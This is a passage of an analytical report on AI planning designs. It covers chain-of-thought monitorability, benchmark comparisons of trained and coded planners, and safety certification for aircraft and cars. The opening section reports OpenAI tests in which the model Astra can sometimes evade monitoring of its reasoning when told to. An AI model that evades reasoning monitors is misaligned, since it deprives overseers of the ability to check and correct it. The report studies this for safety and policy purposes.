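A model's control over its written reasoning doesn't prove that it intends to deceive, a point Inc. Russia also attributes to OpenAI's researchers. But OpenAI's tests found that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when told to. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests.

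The causes are still uncertain. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved, and quite confident that architecture didn't cause the rise in control. But it also found that control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI study, reports that some architectural changes and better text prediction in the first stage of training improve that ability, so architecture could still matter indirectly. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, a finding that a developer has little reason to exaggerate about its own products.

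OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment tests showed the model respecting safety restrictions more often than Sol did. But developers partly rely on written reasoning to interpret such tests, for instance to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, which weakens this justification. OpenAI calls monitoring a key tool for understanding how alignment carries over to new situations, and said it wouldn't accept further decline beyond a limit without another way to show how alignment carries over.

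Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 joint paper, wanted a firmer commitment. They had gone to work at OpenAI, which dismissed them around the start of October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust. Korbak believes the reason was his warnings about monitorability. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, the three ask companies that rely on monitorability not to go ahead with developments that reduce it further. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit to capability until they can monitor models better, for example with an alternative to reading the reasoning (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026).

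### Separate, replaceable, readable or specified?

People can read a model's written reasoning, most dependably on tasks that the model can't do without it. How readable the reasoning is depends on the model as well as the text, because a more capable successor may do the same task with a few vague words or none.

An operator can replace a language model's written reasoning only in a weak sense. The operator can overwrite the plan and let the model continue, but the network may revise the new text or act on something that was never in it. Replacing the way the network compares plans requires further training.

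The written plan isn't separate from the network, because the words do nothing until the network reads them back and acts. Developers can separate the two by having outside code carry out the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does. No designer specified what the plan contains, either. People write the instructions and the training reward, and the network determines the rest, including how many extra steps a dry route is worth.

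## Does competition favour planning trained into the network?

Companies choose a design partly for its capabilities and running costs, so a safer planner may lose out if customers can buy a more capable one. Two well-known essays give reasons to expect competition to push planning into the trained network. Experiments that ran both designs on the same task only partly support this. Coded search still makes trained chess networks stronger, and classical planners still need far less hardware. But with the newest language models, extra structure often adds little for its cost.

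### The argument for the pressure

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that improves with more computing eventually overtakes one that depends on what its designers know. If this is right, a hand-written world model or scoring rule may help for a few years and then limit an agent.

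However, one of the examples in Sutton's essay favours coded search. When Kasparov was defeated in 1997, "massive, deep search" proved far more effective than methods built on human understanding of chess. MuZero, which combines a coded search with learned networks, fits the lesson about as well as an end-to-end agent does. Competition mainly disfavours parts whose content people write, which are also the parts that operators can read most easily.

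Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that AI systems that act will win out over those that only give advice, partly because waiting for people is slow. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. In general, when one step takes a share *p* of the time, speeding up everything else can multiply the overall speed by at most 1/*p*. This is a strong argument against human approval of every plan, but a much weaker one against a coded checker, because a check that takes 1% of the time still allows a hundredfold speedup.

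The essay also argues that an agent can do anything an advice-giving tool can, since it can always choose not to act. Similarly, a large enough network could in principle learn to compute whatever a modular planner computes, so the best network should be at least as good. But this assumes enough data and successful training. The argument also favours separate planners in one respect, because an agent that can write and run code can build a planner whenever it needs one.

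Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

### What separate parts save

Builders also have commercial reasons to keep parts separate. They can improve one part without retraining the others, and reuse it in many tasks. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) gives an example from a system that writes and solves PDDL problems. The researchers replaced the system's orchestrator, the part that decides which step to take next. They swapped GPT-5-mini, a general language model, for HALO, a small model trained for the job. The running cost of orchestration fell from about $0.18–0.22 per task to $0.004, and scores on three groups of benchmarks rose by 3.3, 37.3 and 2.8 percentage points. HALO is itself a trained network, so this shows the value of separation rather than of readable code.

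Reusing a program across tasks can save even more computation. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a heuristic, a program that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A classical search then uses that program on every task in the same domain. An end-to-end planner has to call the language model again for each task, which takes much more computation and doesn't guarantee that the plan is valid.

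*GenePlan* (2026) has a language model write a whole planning program for a domain. Writing it takes time, but the finished program needs only 0.49 seconds per plan on average. It saves time overall once the number of tasks exceeds

k = T_gen / (T_classical − T_program)

where T_gen is the time spent writing the program and the other two are the average times per task for a classical planner and for the program. If writing takes an hour and the classical planner needs 60 seconds a task (both invented figures), the program pays for itself after 61 tasks. A delivery company with thousands of similar routes would gain a lot, while someone who needs a single plan would gain nothing. The method can also fail completely. In one case the generated program solved no problems, although the classical planner solved most of them within 30 minutes each.

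### Chess with and without search

Chess gives the cleanest comparison, because researchers can switch off a program's search and leave its network unchanged. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. They rated the programs in a tournament on the Elo scale, where a player rated *d* points higher than an opponent can expect a share of the points equal to

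1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a point.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The search, which engineers wrote by hand, made each program much stronger. With it, each program's expected score against its own value network alone was at least 93% of the points.

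The same researchers trained a network to play without search. They took 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest one. It reached grandmaster level in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and was rated 2299 in the tournament. AlphaZero, using search and a network a tenth of the size, was rated 171 points higher, though the two were also trained in very different ways.

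The work by Ruoss and colleagues is more than two years old, and it doesn't show the limit of chess without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that they aimed to copy a search-based program rather than to play as well as possible. Their training data came from about 8,900 days of Stockfish's computing time, so the searchless network depended on an external search during training. A company could likewise pay for search once and then sell the cheaper network, which would leave an operator with no search to inspect.

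### External and internal search in language models

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to one network. The network, a language model trained on board games, learned to predict the next position, list the legal moves and estimate their value. For external search, a coded Monte Carlo tree search called the model at each step and used it as a world model. The table gives the estimated chess ratings.

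| Simulations per move | Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

The strongest version had an expected score of about 84% against the same model without search, but each search took 12 minutes. The last doubling of the search added 52 rating points and almost six minutes. That is too slow for games with a normal clock, and most businesses would probably choose a much shorter search.

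For internal search, the researchers trained the model further on search trees written out as text. The model then wrote its own tree and chose a move in a single call, with no outside program. It played better with a larger search budget. In one position, its first estimate favoured a losing idea, but the tree it then wrote led it to the only winning move. The researchers tested only small trees and stopped these games once one side was clearly winning, so the results don't show which kind of search produces stronger play for the same amount of computation.

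Internal search can be readable. This model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and a person could follow the tree move by move. But the tree is a kind of chain of thought, so an operator would still have to test whether the final move depends on it. With external search, the operator can read in the code how the tree determines the final move.

### Formal planning problems

On formal planning problems, the contest between trained networks and classical planners has become much closer. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems overall than the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, but the two had quite different strengths. The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain they solved.

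| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 |
| Making sandwiches | 23 | 44 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 |
| Running lifts | 45 | 36 |
| Directing rovers | 31 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 |
| Collecting and using spanners | 30 | 45 |
| Transporting packages | 33 | 30 |
| Total | 234 | 245 |

A builder who used the better planner in each domain would have solved 279. Knowing which planner to use takes hindsight, but the result suggests that a company could gain more by combining the two than by dropping either.

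Gemini didn't depend much on familiar words. It still solved 231 problems when the researchers replaced every name with random letters, although GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. The comparison covers only finding a valid plan, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one.

The separate planners also need much less computing hardware than the language models. Each planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker language models in the study, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

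The language model isn't always slower, though. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a test on 48 problems in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5.2 solved every problem, taking about 102 seconds on average. Fast Downward solved 13 in one domain and 7 in the other. The researchers deliberately chose problems complex enough to strain classical planners, so these results are closer to the planners' worst case than to their usual performance.

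Classical planners also take more labour to set up. Someone has to write the domain file, whereas a language model can start from a description in plain words. For a warehouse that solves the same kind of problem all day, the file is soon worth the work of writing it. It usually isn't for an assistant that gets a different request every minute, so the pressure towards trained planning seems strongest for such assistants.

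### Do coding agents need a world model in code?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, July 2026) reports a test of how much a separate world model helps.

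All four versions of the agent used the same coding assistant, with access to files and Python. The first had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, much as in WorldCoder. The third also got regular prompts to simplify this program. The fourth also got templates and tools for replaying its past actions in the simulator, and had to make every predicted screen match the recorded one exactly.

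| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

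Requiring a program clearly helped in only one of the four settings where Rodionov tested that requirement by itself. The checked version always ranked first, but a better model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than the choice of version. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with text alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The checked version scored 2.8 points more and used about 3.4 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

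Small gaps in the table could be due to chance, because each agent played each of the 25 games only once. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the checked version scored 4.8 on one game that the simplified version completed with a perfect score. A single failure like that lowers the average by almost 4 points. The games were also public before OpenAI released the two newer models, so the models' training data may have included material about the games.

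A company that cares only about the score would find it hard to justify using the checked program with the newest model. The program leaves behind a simulator that people can read and test against the record, which may make it worthwhile in a safety-critical product. But even in this version, the agent decided whether to run the checks and follow the simulator's plans. Readable code that a network can ignore is much less useful to an operator than a planner that controls the actions.

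### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it, called the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in September 2026 on games it had not made public. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions, and condenses long conversations so that they don't run out of space.

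| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore come from the same model on the same games. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the Standard harness, which exaggerated the progress between models.

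The comparison matters for readability, although neither harness contains a separate planner. In the Standard harness, everything the model remembers about its plans is in notes that outsiders can read. Astra's notes were terse but often decipherable, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. In the other harness, part of the memory is hidden from ARC Prize, though perhaps not from OpenAI. That version was cheaper and performed better, so a company would need a strong reason to choose the readable one. However, ARC Prize changed two things at once, and nobody has shown that the hidden reasoning would help less if outsiders could read it.

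### Scaffolds and simple loops

Developers have built language-model agents both with elaborate scaffolds, which divide the work into fixed steps or roles, and with simple loops in which the model decides what to do next. On ARC-AGI-3, some teams gave exploration, modelling, testing and planning to separate agents, while another used little more than a loop around a Python interpreter. These systems also differ in their models and prompts, so their scores don't show which approach is better.

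Rodionov's first agent had accumulated several connected mechanisms, and he built a simpler family of agents to find out which of them mattered. He later restored one of these mechanisms, a prompt that tells an agent stuck on a level to look for something it has missed. The checked version's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8 to 82.0, but he had also made the game software faster, so the prompt may not explain all of the gain.

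OpenAI's engineers favoured letting the model manage more for itself. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The engineers recommend these settings because OpenAI trains and deploys its models with them. OpenAI sells the service it recommends, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

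Even so, outside tools seem to matter a great deal. Rodionov's text-only agent used the same model on the same public games and scored 96%. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but his agent's ability to save files and run code probably explains much of the gap. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own search algorithms and planners for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program for navigation, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

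Competition may therefore bring back separate planners, but as programs the agent itself writes when they are useful and can change or abandon at any time. People can read these programs but don't decide their objectives.

### What an incident would have to cost

Suppose a modular product is safer but earns less. Whether a builder sells it then depends on how much of the harm the builder has to pay for. All the numbers in this example are invented. An end-to-end product earns 110 per job and causes an incident in 0.1% of jobs. A modular product earns 100 and causes one in 0.02%. If each incident costs the builder *L*, the modular product is more profitable when

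100 − 0.0002L > 110 − 0.001L

which means that *L* must be more than 10/0.0008, or 12,500.

| Builder's cost per incident | End-to-end profit per job | Modular profit per job |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 105 | 99 |
| 12,500 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 90 |

The builder may pay for only part of the harm. If an incident does 50,000 of damage and the builder pays a fifth of it, *L* is 10,000. The builder then makes 100 per job from the end-to-end product and 98 from the modular one, so it chooses the end-to-end product. Counting all the damage, society would be better off by 30 per job with the modular product. Liability rules can close this gap by making the builder pay more, but only up to what the company has.

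The threshold is sensitive to both differences. If the modular product earned 107 instead of 100, it would win once an incident cost the builder more than 3,750. If it still earned 100 but its incident rate were 0.08% instead of 0.02%, the threshold would rise to 50,000. Where the modular product is safer and earns at least as much as its competitor, as it might on routine scheduling problems, it wins whatever an incident costs.

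Builders know much more about what each design earns than about how often it causes incidents. The comparisons in chess, formal planning and ARC-AGI-3 measured success and cost, which are weak evidence of how often either design would do harm in use. In 10,000 jobs, one of the products in the example would cause about ten incidents and the other about two. A company could learn the difference from experience if the incidents were small, but not if a single one could ruin the company.

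## Do certification rules keep planning modular in cars and aircraft?

Where a single failure can kill people, regulators usually require evidence of safety before a system enters service, and the kind of evidence they accept can favour one design over another. Aviation's software standard comes close to requiring a hand-written planner. The newer rules for driverless cars don't, and several leading companies now train the planner and keep a separate check on its plans.

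### Why a trained planner fits aviation's software standard badly

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is safe by following DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The work it requires depends on how serious a software failure could be, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety).

At Level A, developers write requirements for the software, refine them into more detailed ones and write code from those. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. The delivery robot's formula would pass easily, because developers can trace the requirement "one wet cell counts as much as five extra steps" to the line that sets *w* to 5, and trace that line back. In the trained network, no single weight implements the requirement, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight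 helps implement.

Developers must also show that their tests have exercised the code. Suppose a car's program brakes if there is an obstacle and the obstacle is close or the car is going fast. Level A calls for tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Obstacle | Close | Fast | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
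| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the car would have failed test 1. The code that runs a neural network is typically a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero. One photograph will normally run every line and take both branches, which makes test coverage complete. But the engineers have learned almost nothing about whether the network recognises obstacles, because its decisions depend on the weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

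The third difficulty is the failure rate. Rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than one per billion flight hours. DO-178C gives no failure rate for software. Authorities accept a strict development process instead. A developer who couldn't follow that process might try to prove the rate by testing, but even with no failures in *n* hours, 95% confidence would require

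(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which makes *n* about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need some 340 years.

DO-178C doesn't require a planner's search, world model and objective to be separate. It mostly requires that the software's content be specified, though separate parts make that content easier to trace. For example, engineers designed ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, by writing a model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for collisions and needless alerts. A computer then worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a large table. Nobody wrote the table's entries by hand, but people can read the model and penalties that produced them.

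### What the aviation authorities are writing instead

The aviation industry started by listing what was wrong with its existing standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of why those standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also says, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

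Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), explains that requirements passed down from the system to its parts may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour. It therefore also wants evidence about the data and the learning process. Applicants would have to show how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data represents the system's operating conditions, and how well the trained model performs on new inputs.

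A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has been working since 2019 on a standard for equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning as due six months later. A planner that learns from rewards, like the delivery robot's, may therefore have to wait longer for an agreed route to certification than a perception network trained on labelled pictures.

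In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA also has a separate Concept Paper, which is still technical guidance rather than law. The version that EASA (2026) opened for comment from June to 12 August adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where there may be no human user.

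The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it goes into service, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. FAA (2024) slides describe a learned system as a deterministic algorithm, so engineers can repeat a test on it. They would still have to assure each new version. According to the agency's roadmap, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace, this limits how often developers can update the system. For a learning system, assurance would have to be part of the learning process or the operating environment.

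None of these documents requires a modular planner, but they do give builders reasons to add an independent check. EASA says that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool people rely on unchecked does. That principle concerns tools used by aviation organisations, so it doesn't apply directly to an onboard planner. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examined run-time assurance for the aircraft itself and still concluded that AI needs its own new standards and certification processes.

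### The standards for cars and industrial machines

Car makers work with several standards at once.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Electronic safety systems in industry generally |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards when a vehicle works as designed but the design isn't good enough |
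| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles |

ISO 26262 resembles DO-178C. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development. The standard expects traceable requirements and, at level D, strongly recommends the same kind of test coverage used in aviation.

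A trained driving network can cause an accident without malfunctioning, for example by misclassifying a white lorry as bright sky. ISO 21448 covers such cases by requiring engineers to look for situations that expose weaknesses in the design, including situations they haven't yet thought of. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, to AI. It adds requirements for data, testing and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO uses when a field isn't ready for a full standard.

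In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262, a table of software techniques lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for the top three of its four safety levels. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, and developers can depart from the recommendation if they justify doing so. The standard therefore doesn't ban trained components, though people sometimes say it forbids AI, but it also contains no method for assuring them.

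ISO 26262's provision for splitting a safety requirement between independent parts may be the most important rule for the choice of design. Suppose "don't hit the vehicle ahead" is a level D requirement. Engineers can assign level D to a simple checker and only ordinary quality management to the planner it supervises, provided that the checker can enforce the requirement without relying on the planner. This can save a great deal of work, and it saves as much for an end-to-end planner as for a modular one. The checker needs the position of the vehicle ahead, so its sensing must also meet level D.

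### Rules that ask for an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company claims that its van won't hit pedestrians on 50 km/h streets in daylight. If the van has separate parts, the company might present tests of the pedestrian detector and a proof that the planner will stop the van in time. If one network drives the van, the company might present millions of simulated crossings, track tests and evidence that an independent monitor will brake. An assessor could accept either argument. UL 4600, for example, lists what a safety case has to address but doesn't prescribe an architecture or set a pass mark.

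The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules of this kind for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) records. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for parties to a separate agreement that includes the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains the duties. The manufacturer must

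- run an audited safety management system
- state the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself
- test it in simulation, on tracks and on roads
- submit a safety case
- monitor the vehicles and report incidents after sale.

The draft said that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it set no numerical performance requirements and prescribed no technology.

This is still partly regulation of a process, and US car makers object to that. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), complained that the draft regulated companies' internal work, down to the qualifications of staff who run simulations. It also pointed out that the draft would hold the system to the level of "a competent and careful human driver" without defining a baseline. That complaint seems right, because an assessor has to compare the vehicle with something. The complaint about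 internal work matters less for architecture. A company can audit how it finds and manages hazards without tracing requirements to lines of code, so a developer of an end-to-end driver can comply.

Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The law firm Sidley wrote in March that the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation covered automated driving systems at the time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since begun updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

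The UN rules could still become stricter about end-to-end systems. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group consider requirements specific to these systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises the UN working papers. Japan acknowledged that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it was concerned that people can't see how the systems decide, and may not be able to reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. The subject is on the agenda for the group's December meeting, and final drafts are due by January 2029 under the mandate for this phase.

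Regulators can address these concerns without requiring a modular planner. Better recording and exact replay would help with reproducibility, and the rules already require vehicles to store safety data. The Netherlands has proposed moving further from technical requirements by auditing how companies manage AI throughout a product's life. This would avoid AI-specific product tests and a new approval for each model update.

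### From a chain of modules to one network

The classical self-driving car is a modular agent. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a list of objects. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning then searches for a path that scores well on a written cost function, which might cover collisions, comfort and progress.

Each handover discards information. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, looking at her phone, and the perception module reports a stationary box 0.6 metres wide. The prediction module may predict that the box will stay where it is, because the list it receives doesn't record that she hasn't seen the car. Engineers can add an entry for where people are looking, but they have to think of every such detail.

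*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presents UniAD, a research system that keeps modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning but connects them with learned vectors and trains them together. Training can therefore adjust perception to reduce errors in the final path. On recorded drives, UniAD's planned paths led to collisions 0.31% of the time on average, compared with 0.71% for an earlier system trained in a similar way. Other researchers later found that a simple network could score about as well on such recordings using only the car's own speed and motion, without seeing the road, so the test is weak evidence of how well a system drives. UniAD still produces maps and forecasts that people can read, but its planner works from vectors that can carry information those outputs don't show.

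Tesla went further with version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024. According to the company, it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a network trained on video. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that Tesla made the change because, among other reasons, it is hard to define what perception should pass to planning. He also argued that nobody can write down all the trade-offs of driving, such as whether to go through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. The delivery robot's *w* sets one such trade-off, but a car would need thousands of these values.

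Wayve, a British company, trains one network to drive in many cities and types of vehicle. It does this mainly because a trained network can be used in a new city without engineers first mapping the city in detail and adjusting rules for it.

Other companies have kept separate parts or an outer check:

- **Waymo**, which runs driverless taxis, described its current design in December 2025. Training can adjust the whole driver from end to end, but the driver also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer on the vehicle checks the paths it generates. Waymo says that the explicit outputs help it test the system and verify its decisions.
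- **Mobileye**, an Israeli supplier, combines trained networks with written rules. Amnon Shashua, its chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, argue that end-to-end training only moves the hand-written work elsewhere, because engineers have to remove bad but common habits, such as rolling through stop signs, from the training data. They also doubt that more data will make rare errors rare enough.
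- **Nvidia** runs a trained driver alongside a classical one. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, explained in January 2026 that a safety evaluator lets the trained driver act when it is confident about the situation and otherwise hands over to the classical system, whose decisions engineers can trace.

Mobileye published its best-known safety rules in 2017. The minimum gap behind another vehicle is

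d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The rear vehicle might accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and will then brake at *b* or more. The front vehicle might brake at up to *B*. If both travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 m/s², the gap has to be 19.3 metres. Like the braking monitor, this rule can be applied by a program to any planner's path.

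### What the crash data can show

Waymo has published the most evidence. In a 2025 paper, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo reports a 91% reduction in such crashes over 127 million miles to September 2025. In an earlier study of 25.3 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

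These are large differences, and insurance claims are a useful check because Waymo doesn't decide who files them. But the company took part in all three analyses. The mileage is also too small to conclude much about deaths. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles and have a 22% chance of none.

NHTSA's investigations are more independent, although they don't produce crash rates. In October 2025 it opened one into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the driving software had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. The same month, it began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove round a stopped school bus, and Waymo recalled its software in December. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said that the car had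 braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

These records can't be used to compare modular with end-to-end driving. Tesla's supervised system has a person ready to take over, so its crash rate reflects both the software and the driver. Tesla's system relies on cameras and operates almost anywhere, whereas Waymo's also uses radar and lidar and operates only in chosen areas. Waymo's planner is itself largely trained. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA (2026) has also streamlined the reporting requirements, which makes counts from different years harder to compare.

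Near misses could provide evidence sooner. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested warning signs of crashes on 1,402 human crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If every company reported such measures in the same way, regulators could compare designs with far fewer miles of driving. But the indicator is based on human driving, and a trained planner might fail in ways that don't begin with a short gap.

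### The planner or the checker?

In aviation, certification keeps planning in written code, at least for the most critical functions, partly because there is no agreed standard yet for certifying a trained planner. Once authorities accept evidence about data and testing instead of traceable code, builders will no longer need a written planner for certification, though a readable one may still cost less to assure.

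For cars, the rules mostly encourage companies to add a separate checker around the planner. ISO 26262 requires less work on a planner if an independent component supervises it, and a safety case is easier to argue if a simple program prevents the worst outcomes. But fear of accidents, lawsuits and recalls may explain the checkers as much as certification does, and the two influences are hard to separate. Waymo adopted its checks in the United States, which had no federal safety standard for automated driving, and Mobileye published its distance rule nine years before the UN adopted Regulation 185.

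An outer checker preserves much less than a modular planner would, because operators can read and change the checker's limits but not the trade-offs the trained network makes within them. For example, a distance rule wouldn't stop a car from passing a stopped school bus, since the car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle as it passes. Engineers could add a rule about school buses, but with each such prohibition they would again be writing part of the objective themselves.

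The UN rules also don't cover driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A system that the driver has to supervise falls under other rules, even if its network does nearly all of the driving.

### Would such rules reach software agents?

A coding or office assistant doesn't need a certificate like an aircraft's. The closest legal equivalent is the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Outside regulated products, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the use its provider intends. An agent sold to rank job applicants is generally high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use, but the same model sold to organize folders generally isn't, even if it could badly damage the files.

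Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. They must also document the system's general logic and what they designed it to optimise. This documentation rule comes closest to requiring a written objective, but a developer could satisfy it by describing the training reward. As with the delivery robot's network, that description wouldn't show what the agent had learned to pursue.

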